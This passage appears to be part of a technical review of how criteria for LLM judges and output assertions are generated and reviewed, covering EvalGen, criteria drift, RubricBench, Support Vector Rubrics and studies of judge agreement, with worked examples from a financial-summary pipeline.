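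A judge can also withhold its verdict in doubtful cases. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set an uncertainty threshold so that, with high confidence, the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives stays below a chosen limit. If its uncertainty is above the threshold, the judge searches the web, and if it is still too uncertain, it marks the case for a person. For the financial pipeline, this would mean reviewing a few summaries by hand instead of rejecting good ones.

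Shankar and colleagues leave open which outputs a developer should label. It is sensible to start with outputs on which the candidate checks disagree, because an output that every check passes doesn't help the developer choose between them. However, a sample chosen this way has a higher proportion of difficult cases than live traffic, so the developer still needs a random sample to estimate the false failure rate.

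## What developers change when they review generated criteria

SPADE selects checks without first asking developers whether they want the criteria behind them. Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen a few months later so that people could edit the criteria first, then grade outputs while a model writes the checks. Other researchers have since watched doctors, lawyers and teachers review generated criteria. Reviewers usually keep most of the list, delete a few items and add one or two. This could mean the criteria are good, or that people accept whatever a model suggests.

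### EvalGen step by step

EvalGen runs inside ChainForge, an open-source tool for testing prompts. The developer starts with a prompt template and a batch of outputs.

1. The developer asks for suggested criteria, writes some by hand, or grades at least five outputs first.
2. GPT-4 suggests criteria based on the prompt and marks each one for checking by code or by an LLM judge. The developer can reword, delete or add criteria and change the type of check.
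3. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion. EvalGen runs each candidate on all the outputs as soon as it is ready, and drops any that crash.
4. Meanwhile, the developer gives outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and can stop at any time.
5. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the grades, within a limit on false failures.
6. A report card shows how well each check matches the grades, along with the coverage and false failure rate (FFR) of the whole set.

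EvalGen chooses which outputs to show for grading by estimating how likely each one is to be bad. Let s(f) be the share of outputs that pass check f, and let f(e) be 1 if output e passes and 0 if it fails. The score is

σ(e) = Σ s(f) × (1 − f(e))

(The paper prints f(e) where this formula has 1 − f(e), but its explanation fits only the version above.) Suppose 90% of financial summaries pass the highlights check and only 20% pass an overly strict tone judge. A summary that fails only the highlights check scores 0.9, and one that fails only the tone judge scores 0.2. EvalGen alternates between high-scoring and low-scoring outputs to get a mix of good and bad ones. In trials with 16 grades each, this gave better results than random selection, which varied widely between trials.

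Developers grade each output as a whole, which saves time but can lead EvalGen to select the wrong check. In the earlier example of ten summaries, numbers 7 to 10 are bad, but only 7 and 8 have too many highlights. A correct highlights check flags those two, so its coverage is 50% with no false failures. Its alignment, the harmonic mean of coverage and 1 − FFR, is 0.67. Suppose another candidate measures the summary's length in words and happens to flag 7, 8 and 10. Its alignment is 0.86, so EvalGen would select it over the correct check, even though number 10 is bad for a different reason. Grading each criterion separately would prevent this, and several people who tried EvalGen asked for that option.

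### The comparison with SPADE

Shankar and colleagues compared the two systems on two pipelines. One extracted six kinds of information from 84 records of doctor-patient conversations without revealing personal details. The other wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded all the outputs.

| Pipeline and system | Checks | Coverage | FFR | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
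| Medical, EvalGen | 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Medical, SPADE | 5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Product, EvalGen | 4 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Product, SPADE | 9 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

For EvalGen on the product pipeline, for example, alignment is 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61) = 0.66.

EvalGen matched or beat SPADE with fewer checks. SPADE's medical checks included one for neutral tone that the researchers hadn't wanted. One of its product checks searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", whereas EvalGen had a judge decide whether the description was positive throughout.

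Neither system did well in absolute terms. On the medical pipeline, each caught only nine of the 27 bad outputs. On the product pipeline, EvalGen caught 36 of the 49 bad descriptions but also flagged 20 of the 51 good ones, so more than a third of the descriptions it flagged were good. The researchers first set the FFR limit at 10% for both pipelines but had to raise it to 40% for the product pipeline because SPADE couldn't find an acceptable set.

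The alignment score makes these results look better than they are. Flagging outputs by coin toss would give a coverage and an FFR of 0.5 each, and so an alignment of 0.50, which is slightly above the medical score. An alignment near 0.5 therefore does not mean that a set is half right. The medical checks are still better than chance, since flagging a random 10% of outputs would catch only 10% of the bad ones.

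The comparison is also weak evidence of how much an ordinary developer would gain by editing the criteria, because the research team both chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs. The team's criteria covered all three common faults: personal information in the medical outputs, and negative reviews and excessive length in the product descriptions. A developer seeing a new pipeline's outputs for the first time wouldn't have that advantage. EvalGen and SPADE also select checks differently, so the gain on the product pipeline may not come only from the criteria. In EvalGen's favour, it used only 16 grades per pipeline, while SPADE used all of them.

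### What nine practitioners did

Shankar and colleagues then watched nine people experienced in building LLM pipelines use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The supplied prompt told the model to extract up to three well-known people or other entities from a tweet, describe each in a sentence, and leave out hashtags.

Six participants asked for suggestions straight away, one wrote a criterion first, and two graded outputs first. After seeing the suggestions, participants typically removed some and added one or two of their own. One was initially put off by seeing seven criteria, but found that those left after a few deletions covered everything. Another pointed out that response latency and stability over time make no sense as criteria for a single output. Participants rarely changed the type of check, even in the few cases where EvalGen proposed using a judge to count words.

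Developers also deleted criteria without complaint when EvalGen had found no good check for them. This removes a requirement because GPT-4 failed to implement it, even though the developer may still care about it. For the financial template, the rule to use only the table would be the most likely to be deleted this way. Developers could keep such criteria on a separate list and occasionally check outputs against them by hand.

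At the end, participants rated how strongly they agreed that the checks aligned with their grades, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The nine ratings were 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. The person who gave the 1 had earlier called the automatic suggestions "sweet", so someone can like the suggested criteria and still distrust the checks built from them.

Some of the mismatch came from criteria that people understood differently. Two participants had a rule against hashtags and got the same check, which searched for the # character. One wanted that check, but the other didn't want the model to extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all. Further grading couldn't help the second participant because every candidate check used the same reading of the rule. Rewording the criterion would have helped, but this participant only worked out what the rule should mean after grading several outputs.

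When participants looked at a table of every check's verdict on all 100 outputs, eight of the nine went down the columns looking for failures, to see whether each was deserved. Only one read across the rows to see whether bad outputs had passed. Reviewing only the failures reveals checks that are too strict, but not missing criteria.

### Criteria drift

Five participants changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add new ones when they came across new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them had a criterion that the extracted entities must be proper nouns, and at first they marked down any output that broke this rule. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One also gave bad grades to outputs they didn't consider bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

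Shankar and colleagues conclude from this criteria drift that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. If they are right, extra passes over the template can't produce a complete list either.

Participants had less than an hour with somebody else's prompt, so their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this. They argue that the criteria changed to fit the outputs, so new inputs or a new model could change them again. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme halfway through a pile of essays, and to courts, which keep interpreting a standard as new cases arrive. The analogies are reasonable, but the sessions were too short to test the claim.

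Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) followed people for longer in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. They had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, among other model-generated ideas. The reliability of the overall rating was 0.586, where 1 means identical ratings. A person's score had to change by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale before the difference could confidently be called real. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could be chance, so "drift" may be too strong a word for what was mostly inconsistency. The weight participants gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed stable.

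That suggests people's priorities are steadier than their verdicts, which favors writing a list in advance. But Zhang and colleagues supplied the eight qualities themselves, so participants could not add their own, which is half of what the EvalGen users did. Zhang and colleagues also tuned a model's scoring to match the first round of ratings and used it to select new ideas. The apparent improvement disappeared once they accounted for how each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed. An EvalGen report card has the same weakness, because it measures agreement with grades that the same person might not give again a month later.

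If the drift consists only of a new criterion, the rest of a list written in advance stays intact. A developer who discovers invented figures in some financial summaries can add a criterion against them and keep the limit of five highlights. Reinterpreting a criterion does more damage, because it can also make earlier grades wrong. An output marked bad under "all entities must be proper nouns" may be good under "most", and then any coverage or FFR based on the old grade is wrong too. The developer has to regrade at least the outputs that the change affects.

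Developers may also reinterpret a criterion because they have got used to the model's output. Someone who has read 30 summaries with six highlights may start to think six is fine. It may well be, but if the web page has room for only five, the original criterion was right and the summaries are wrong.

Outputs can expose gaps in a list of criteria without a person involved. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), new criteria come from comparing pairs of answers during a model's training. The added criteria included requirements for evidence and a rule against listing too many details, and the rubrics mostly grew longer and stricter. Criteria drift therefore has causes besides human indecision, and it seems a better reason to revise a list than to go without one. Even the two EvalGen users who graded outputs first later asked for suggested criteria.

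### How much other reviewers change

In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), Chopra, Shankar and colleagues tested Attune, a tool that scores records such as essays, leases or patient notes. It has a model compare records in pairs, then derives criteria from the reasons the model gives. Eight specialists in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation used it for 35 to 40 minutes each. Five added one or two criteria, and five deleted one to three.

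Developers deleted criteria that were too specific, redundant or overlapping. They removed one about broad indemnity clauses because it was relevant to only one lease, and another called "Addresses Both Sides" because it repeated two separate criteria for positive and negative points. They added criteria after reading records. An emergency surgeon added one for the patient's age because blood loss is more dangerous for children, and a teaching assistant added criteria for opening hooks and grammatical errors after noticing both in essays.

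Unlike the EvalGen users, these specialists rarely returned to the criteria after the first inspection. The criteria came from the records, so they may have needed less correction. The specialists also kept changing how the criteria combined into scores, so some of the drift may have appeared in the scoring instead. The tool also made it awkward to change what a criterion meant, and several participants deleted criteria and added them again with new definitions.

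Some participants added a criterion, saw that no record met it, and took this as reassurance that the original list was complete. But a result of "false" for every record could also mean that the criterion was badly worded or that the model applied it wrongly. Trying the criterion on a record that clearly meets it would show whether it works.

*CLR-voyance* (2026) gives percentages for clinicians who reviewed AI-generated criteria about hospital patients. The table sets these beside the two user studies.

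| Reviewers | Removed | Added | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalGen, nine practitioners | Some suggestions | 1–2 each | Not counted |
| Attune, eight specialists | 1–3 each, by five people | 1–2 each, by five people | Not counted |
| *CLR-voyance*, spine cases | 16.9% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| *CLR-voyance*, obesity cases | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |

The clinicians removed far more criteria than they added. As in the *PROMPTEVALS* audits, missing items are harder to notice than unwanted ones, so the low rate of additions is weak evidence that the lists were complete. It is also unclear why the two specialties differed. *CLR-voyance* attributes the difference to a more conservative approach among the obesity clinicians, who treated the list as a screening tool. The spine criteria may also have been worse, or the spine clinicians may have been more willing to type.

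### Whether few edits mean a good list

In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz argues that reviewing a model's proposals is the wrong way to involve people. Someone who sees the model's answer before forming an opinion tends to agree with it, especially under time pressure. If that happens with criteria, the low editing rates in the table partly reflect this tendency to agree.

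Dietz therefore proposes reversing the order. The expert first reads outputs in random order, without knowing which system wrote them, and highlights passages or makes short notes about what matters. A model then turns each note into a precise question for a judge, but never suggests what should matter. Before accepting a question, the expert can see which outputs match it, with the relevant quotations, and can change the wording if it matches too many or too few.

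This would probably reduce anchoring, the pull towards an answer one has already seen, but it defeats the main purpose of asking a model for criteria, which is to help developers who find them hard to write. In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues gave six people 50 exchanges between patients and a hospital chatbot. The participants could easily pick out bad replies but struggled to explain what was wrong with them. They also disagreed with each other. One wanted the chatbot to skip expressions of sympathy and get to the point, while two others valued them as a sign of empathy.

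Dietz's notes and highlights are meant to make explaining easier, but the tool is a prototype and Dietz reports no user study. The evidence for anchoring comes from other kinds of AI-assisted decisions, so how strongly it affects people reviewing criteria is unknown. Researchers could measure this by adding a few bad criteria to a generated list, removing a few good ones, and counting how many of these changes reviewers notice. For the financial template, a developer could take a minute to write down three or four requirements before opening the suggestions. Any requirements missing from the generated list would show how much the model overlooked.

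### Reviewing as a team

Several people usually have opinions about a product's outputs. For *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who had evaluated language models in teams, half of them from the same project. Subject experts typically contributed requirements, and developers or project leaders decided which ones to implement. One interviewee complained that "they just picked some that they think the LLM could correctly do". EvalGen users took the same shortcut when they deleted criteria without good checks, but in a team, the person who drops a requirement may not be the person who wanted it.

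The researchers then had four teaching experts write criteria together in MultEval, a tool in which members propose changes, vote on them and attach examples. The experts first compared their own lists and agreed on vocabulary, which removed duplicates early. The team's administrator then accepted each proposal without reviewing it. The experts still struggled with how specific to make each criterion.

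Voting is a more formal way to settle disagreements. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three medical experts vote to keep or delete each candidate criterion and can suggest new wording. A criterion needs two votes to be kept. This filters out one person's odd preferences, but it also deletes a rule whose importance only one specialist recognises. If the reason for a vote concerns safety, the team should discuss it before counting the votes.

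In the process described in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a model flags each criterion that looks ambiguous or bundled, and an expert chooses to keep, reword, split, merge or delete it. Another reviewer then runs the model again on the revised list. The lists usually took two or three rounds to settle, even though experts had written them. Using the model's flags only to decide what to look at first is sensible, because the frontier model in the *RIFT* experiment often found fault with sound rubrics.

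Reviewers find different problems when they read the criteria than when they read the results. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts who edited draft criteria in a shared document mostly made them more descriptive. They didn't notice that they disagreed with the judge until they saw its scores beside the chatbot's answers. Rewording a criterion also doesn't guarantee a different verdict. The judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* often gave the same verdict after a criterion's meaning had been reversed.

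*Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) starts from experts' comments on outputs. A model maps the comments onto an existing rubric, strengthens the criteria they touch on, and adds new criteria only where the comments reveal a gap. This keeps the revision tied to faults that people noticed. However, the process as described never deletes a criterion. A set of assertions revised this way would reject more good outputs with each round, so it also needs a step that removes assertions.

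### Help with revising

*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether feedback helps people write better rubrics. Its tool scores a draft rubric on whether the criteria fit the task, the performance levels are distinct, and the language is descriptive. It explains each score and can write an improved rubric, which the user can adopt with one click. The rubrics grade writing on several levels instead of with yes-or-no items.

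Thirty-six people, nearly all university students, each wrote two rubrics from scratch with one of three kinds of feedback. An LLM judge scored the results out of 100.

| Feedback | Average score |
|---|---|
| iRULER, with explanations and suggested rubrics | 86.3 |
| Scores on the same three points, plus a chat | 79.7 |
| An overall score and comment, plus a chat | 78.4 |

The judge applied the same three-point standard that the tool had used for its feedback, so part of the gain may come from fitting the rubrics to that standard. iRULER also scored higher with a second judge prompt that left out the standard, by 83.1 to 77.4 and 76.8, which is somewhat better evidence. Bai and colleagues had two writing tutors check the judge's scores for essays and found high agreement, but nobody checked its scores for rubrics. The experiment also doesn't show that the better-scoring rubrics grade writing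 more accurately.

A smaller trial comes closer to what a developer does. Six people wrote a rubric, used it on an essay, and could then revise it. They averaged 1.9 rounds of revision. One found that the organisation criterion was also measuring grammar and narrowed it to structure. Another said that using the rubric straight away exposed its flaws, but that judging the rubric and the essay at the same time felt like "my brain was splitting in two". Developers may find it easier to grade a batch of outputs first and revise the criteria afterwards.

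### What evaluation tools offer

In 2024, Shankar and colleagues found that tools such as promptfoo let developers write criteria for an LLM judge but gave them little help in comparing its verdicts with their own. *EvalAssist* (Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM web tool built around that kind of comparison, where developers can write, test and share criteria. Several hundred people at IBM had used it. The tool also estimates how certain a judge is and checks whether the order of two answers affects its choice.

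A second paper on the tool, *EvalAssist* (2025), describes the workflow. Users start from a catalogue of ready-made criteria or write their own, try them on a few examples and revise them. Once satisfied, they download a notebook with the code to run the criteria on a large dataset. They can also save a criterion with the examples used to test it, which helps when criteria drift because they can rerun the old examples after every change of wording.

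DeepEval, another evaluation tool, recommends checks but doesn't write them for the task. According to Ryan and colleagues, it bases its recommendations on a fixed series of questions, such as whether the product retrieves documents and whether safety is a priority. Two products with the same answers would get the same recommendations, whatever their prompts contain. This makes the recommendations predictable and easy to review, but they can't include a check specific to one prompt, such as a limit of five highlights.

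In *Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues added a generator of artificial test examples to EvalAssist for developers who have few real outputs. The practitioners they consulted worried about circularity, where a model is judged by criteria it derived itself. Artificial examples could add to the circularity if the same model also writes them. Developers can break it by deciding for themselves, before seeing the judge's verdict, whether each saved example should pass.

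## Generated criteria compared with criteria written by people

People who review a model's list of criteria see it before they form their own, so their few edits can't show how an independent list would differ. *RubricBench* contains 1,147 pairs of answers, each with criteria that people wrote after seeing only the request. It measures how often a judge picks the better answer with those criteria, with criteria it writes itself, and with no criteria.

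### How the benchmark works

The *RubricBench* team took its pairs from three existing collections, HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2, which already record the better answer. The requests cover chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following, and safety. Most pairs in those collections are easy, so the team kept a pair only if it was difficult in at least one of three ways:

- The request combines several requirements, some of them unstated. Explaining blockchain to grandparents, for example, rules out jargon.
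- The worse answer looks better. It is at least one and a half times as long, has neater formatting, or sounds more confident.
- When judge models reasoned about the pair, at least two kinds of fault appeared, such as an invented step or a forgotten instruction.

For each request, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer merged their lists and kept only the criteria they agreed on, usually four to six. The team also tried some of the lists on other answers, which it didn't do with the generated criteria.

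The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer.

| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria | Gap between own and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
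| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

(The paper prints a gap of 27.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, but its two accuracy figures differ by 28.3.)

The gap between generated criteria and criteria written by people is about 26 points on average. In tests by Shen and colleagues, lists written from the prompt alone made judges worse. These generated criteria helped, but by less than seven points for every judge except DeepSeek. The table doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may write better lists, but the newer models among those tested narrowed the gap only slightly.

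People also did worse with generated criteria. On a sample of 100 pairs, two human evaluators picked the better answer 92% of the time with human-written criteria and 61% of the time with criteria from Gemini. The team didn't test the evaluators without criteria, so it is unclear whether Gemini's criteria misled them or just didn't help.

Even with criteria written by people, the most accurate judge was wrong on almost 15% of pairs. In one case, a judge noted that an answer lacked the complete replacement code the criteria required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. In another, the criteria required the name of a real NFL quarterback, neither answer gave one, and the judge decided by counting how many other criteria each answer met. A set of assertions does not let an answer's other strengths make up for a failed requirement in this way.

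### More computation

Sampling more generated rubrics for each request didn't close the gap. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. Having the model revise its rubric repeatedly didn't close it either. Gemini's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 58.6%, then fell to 58.2%.

Two human criteria chosen at random helped Gemini far more than 32 generated rubrics did. It reached 75.4% with two human criteria and 85.3% with eight.

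### What the generated lists contain

To see what was wrong with the generated lists, the team matched them against the human ones. If a human list has M criteria and H of them match at least one generated criterion, then

rubric recall = H / M

If a generated list has K criteria and U of them match no human criterion, then

hallucination rate = U / K

A match has to test the same thing with about the same breadth. Suppose people wrote four criteria for the financial template: no more than five highlights, a professional and neutral tone, only information from the table, and no repeated highlights. A model writes five:

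| Generated criterion | Matches a human criterion? |
|---|---|
| At most five highlights | Yes |
| Uses only the table | Yes |
| The summary is well written | No, much broader than the tone rule |
| Each highlight has a bold heading | No |
| Mentions the largest change in the table | No |

Recall is 2/4 (50%), and the hallucination rate is 3/5 (60%). "Hallucination" is a harsh term here, because the last criterion is sensible even though the people didn't write it.

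The team scored five published methods of generating rubrics: CheckEval, OpenRubric, Auto-Rubric, RocketEval and TICK.

| Method | Criteria per list | Recall | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

The best method, CheckEval, missed almost half of the human criteria, even though it starts from general criteria that people chose. The hallucination rates depend partly on list length. If a human list has five items and each matches one generated item, a generated list of 15 has ten unmatched items and a hallucination rate of 67%, however good the list is. A model did the matching, and people agreed with its results on 79% of a sample of 200 items.

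Missing criteria can't explain the whole gap. OpenRubric's recall of 47.5% means that a typical list includes two or three of the human criteria. Yet Gemini reached only 58.1% with OpenRubric lists, compared with 75.4% with just two human criteria. The other dozen or so items seem to make the useful ones less effective. Karkehabadi and colleagues similarly concluded, in their work on due diligence, that the limit is ranking candidate criteria, not generating them. Difficulty with ranking would also explain why sampling 32 rubrics didn't help.

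Some of the surplus criteria are unnecessary. The team had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how much each criterion mattered to the request, on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 17.9% of generated criteria and 10.1% of human ones. Strict but unnecessary criteria made up 13.7% of the generated set and 8.4% of the human one. These differences are modest, and the human figures could mean either that experts also write pointless criteria or that Haiku sometimes missed the point of a good one.

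### An impossible request

One user asked for generic Java code to convert SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and wanted it "to handle all the cases". No short program can do that. The criteria written by people require an answer to acknowledge this, define which queries it supports, and provide code for those.

The generated criteria are based on a literal reading of the request and require complete coverage. They also require a particular software library and programming pattern that the user never mentioned. One answer presented a partial converter as handling everything. The other explained that full coverage was unrealistic and proposed a limited version. A judge using the generated criteria accepted the misleading answer and rejected the honest one.

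The paper uses the same request again as an example of judges misapplying human criteria. In that example, one answer compiles but leaves the conversion logic as comments, and the paper treats the judge's preference for it as a mistake. Unless the two examples use different pairs of answers, it is hard to see how the honest answer can also be the one with working code.

A second case is more debatable, because the user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human criteria require the answer to ask for the rate and not guess it, so an answer that assumed a rate of 3% lost the comparison. Many users would probably prefer a calculation with a clearly stated assumption, so the gap in this case measures agreement with one view of good service.

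Developers can expect the same kind of problem when an input doesn't suit the template. If the financial pipeline receives an empty table, the right output is a sentence explaining that there is nothing to summarise. A generated check for "contains at least one highlight" would reject that sentence and pass a summary with an invented figure. The template doesn't mention empty tables, so a model given only the template would have to account for them without being prompted to.

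### How far the choice of pairs widens the gap

Testing only on difficult pairs can widen the gap in a judge's accuracy between generated and human-written criteria. If a judge is right on 800 of 1,000 ordinary pairs with generated criteria and 900 with human ones, the gap is ten percentage points. Suppose a filter then removes 700 pairs that the judge gets right with either set. On the remaining 300, the judge is right 100 times with generated criteria and 200 times with human ones. The gap is now 33 points, although neither set of criteria has changed.

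*RubricBench* shows signs of this effect. With no criteria, two of the seven judges did clearly worse than a coin toss, as expected when pairs are chosen because the worse answer looks better. PPE, one of the three sources, is much easier before filtering. Without criteria, GPT-4o judged 67.1% of PPE pairs correctly in tests by Shen and colleagues, while the best judge on *RubricBench* got 57.3% right. Nobody has measured the gap on an ordinary, unfiltered sample, so 27 points is best read as the gap on hard cases. Developers care about hard cases because a person skimming the results would also miss a bad output that is confidently worded and well formatted.

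The gap also depends on the type of request. The figures below are for OpenRubric lists, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge.

| Type of request | Generated criteria | Human criteria | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 74.2% | 85.5% | 11.3 |
| Science and mathematics | 65.2% | 84.4% | 19.2 |
| Chat | 54.4% | 82.1% | 27.7 |
| Coding | 59.0% | 88.2% | 29.2 |
| Safety | 25.3% | 91.3% | 66.0 |

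Instruction following most resembles a prompt template that states its requirements, and the gap there is less than half the overall gap. With DeepSeek as the judge, it was only 8.1 points. These results are rough because they come from about a hundred pairs, but they make sense, since a model has little to get wrong when it only has to turn "at most five highlights" into a criterion.

Generated criteria can miss cases where a model should refuse. When a request asked for a fetishistic description of a real celebrity, the generated criteria checked whether the answer supplied the details, while the human criteria required a refusal. Templates rarely list everything a product should refuse to do, so developers should write the criteria for refusals by hand.

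### Learning criteria from preferred answers

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, almost closed the gap between generated and human-written criteria without using any human-written ones. They argue that models write general criteria, such as clarity and completeness, that both answers in a close pair meet. Their method looks for criteria that distinguish the two answers.

It starts with HelpSteer3, where people have marked the preferred answer in each pair. A model reads both answers and proposes criteria that tell them apart, which go into a shared bank. A small network then learns which criteria suit which requests, and each criterion gets a weight. To compare two answers, a judge checks both against each selected criterion. Let zᵢ be 1 if only the first answer passes criterion i, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if the results are the same, plus or minus 0.25 depending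 on which answer the judge thinks is better on that point. Then

F = Σᵢ αᵢwᵢzᵢ

where αᵢ is the criterion's relevance to this request and wᵢ is its general weight. The first answer wins if F is positive.

Suppose the weight αᵢwᵢ is 0.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for tone. The first financial summary passes on accuracy and the second fails, so z is 1.25. Both pass on tone, but the second is slightly better, so z is −0.25. The weighted sum F is 0.5 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.55, so the first summary ranks higher.

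After each round of training, the method finds the pairs it got wrong or barely got right. It has a model write additional plausible but inferior answers to the same requests. It then looks for criteria that would catch those answers and removes criteria that contribute little. The name comes from support vector machines, a type of classifier whose boundary depends on the examples closest to it.

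With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the results on *RubricBench* were:

| Criteria | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| The judge's own | 59.0% |
| Support Vector Rubrics, six per request | 82.8% |
| Human | 83.1% |

GPT-5.4, a stronger model, scored 61.1% with no criteria and 60.3% with its own, so a better judge didn't produce the gain.

But the method had information that the other generated lists lacked. It learned from more than 34,000 labelled pairs in HelpSteer3, which is also one of the sources of *RubricBench*. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long runs of words with their benchmarks, but this can't remove the labellers' shared habits and preferences. On three other benchmarks, they describe the method only as competitive with existing reward models. On safety, it reached 83.8%, compared with 92.5% for human criteria.

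The result also complicates the diagnosis in *RubricBench*. The six criteria come from a bank used for every request, yet they work almost as well as criteria that people wrote for each request. Knowing which qualities usually decide a close comparison may therefore matter more than spotting every requirement in the request, at least for choosing between two answers. A developer with a few dozen labelled outputs can't train such a bank, but can still use its central step, which is to show a model one good and one bad output and ask what separates them.

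### Criteria from one model, used by another

A developer may have a large model write criteria and a cheaper one apply them. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (*Learning to Judge*, 2026) tested whether criteria transfer between models, using their GER-Eval framework. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote criteria for two tasks, and other models used those criteria to score the same outputs.

The table shows the range of agreement across criteria, measured by the intraclass correlation. The correlation is close to 1 when the judges nearly agree on each output's score, and close to 0 when their scores for the same output differ as much as scores for different outputs.

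| Criteria written by | Dialogue replies | Biomedical summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.73 to 0.81 | −0.02 to 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 to 0.78 | 0.00 to 0.19 |

The paper's text gives a range of about 0.7 to 0.8 for dialogue, but only Llama's criteria fit that range. GPT-4o's creativity (0.40) and humour (0.49) criteria fell well below it, while its depth and coherence criteria transferred well.

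The failure on biomedical summaries probably has little to do with who wrote the criteria. Even when the models applied human criteria to those summaries, their scores correlated with human scores at only −0.09 to 0.30. The paper's description of the scoring prompt lists the task, the criterion and the summary, but not the source article. If the models had to rate accuracy and coverage without the article, they could only guess, and different models would guess differently. The *RIFT* taxonomy calls this fault ungrounded verification.

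In Siro and colleagues' dialogue experiments, when sample scores were added to the prompt, all five models kept closer to their earlier scores with human criteria (correlations of 0.89 to 0.95) than with their own (0.57 to 0.89). These results don't support the paper's conclusion that models interpret their own criteria best, human criteria moderately well and other models' criteria worst. So a developer can reasonably have one model write a tone criterion and another apply it, after checking a few verdicts. For criteria about facts, supplying the source material matters more than using the same model to write and apply them.

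### Judges that agree and are still wrong

Agreement among judges who use a generated list doesn't show that the list is good. Any two judges who carefully followed the list for the SQL request, for example, would agree to reject the honest answer. Dhole makes the related point that similarity to human criteria isn't enough unless the criteria lead to better judgements.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured consistency and sensitivity separately. They made small edits to texts in four domains, some changing only the style and others changing something that human annotators agreed should matter. On a scale where 1 is best, judges scored 0.945 for ignoring changes of style but only 0.319 for responding to changes of substance. The judges tended to detect when a claim became broader but miss when it became more certain. In a financial summary, for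 example, they could miss a change from "sales may recover" to "sales will recover".

Judges can also agree more closely on a ranking of models than on individual outputs. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), three frontier judges scored outputs from 32 models. Their rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual outputs had a correlation of 0.72. Giving judges only a shared rubric structure restored 62% of their total agreement, so much of a consensus can come from the form of the rubric. The lower correlation is the relevant one for assertions, because they accept or reject one output at a time.

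*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a similar split in a small study of human rights cases. Three model judges agreed with one another more than three human annotators did, but their scores for individual cases didn't match the human scores. The models and the annotators still ranked the three experimental settings in the same order. A judge may therefore be good enough to choose between two versions of a prompt but unreliable on a particular output.

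A judge's verdicts can be consistent over time and still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), two judges in commercial use gave nearly the same results on repeated tests, with a reliability above 0.95, but strongly favoured answers because of their position. Comparing verdicts with each other can't reveal a mistake they share, so someone has to compare them with labelled outputs.

### Expert criteria that miss quality

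So far, human criteria have served as the standard. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested criteria from legal experts and found that they also did poorly. The benchmark has 30 tasks from commercial law, such as drafting a closing checklist or analysing a motion to dismiss. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to make them intermediate, good or excellent in six respects, including depth, precision and nuance.

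Fifty-one lawyers then judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with the expert rubric or compared them two at a time and picked the better one.

| | Expert rubric | Comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Individual judgements in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

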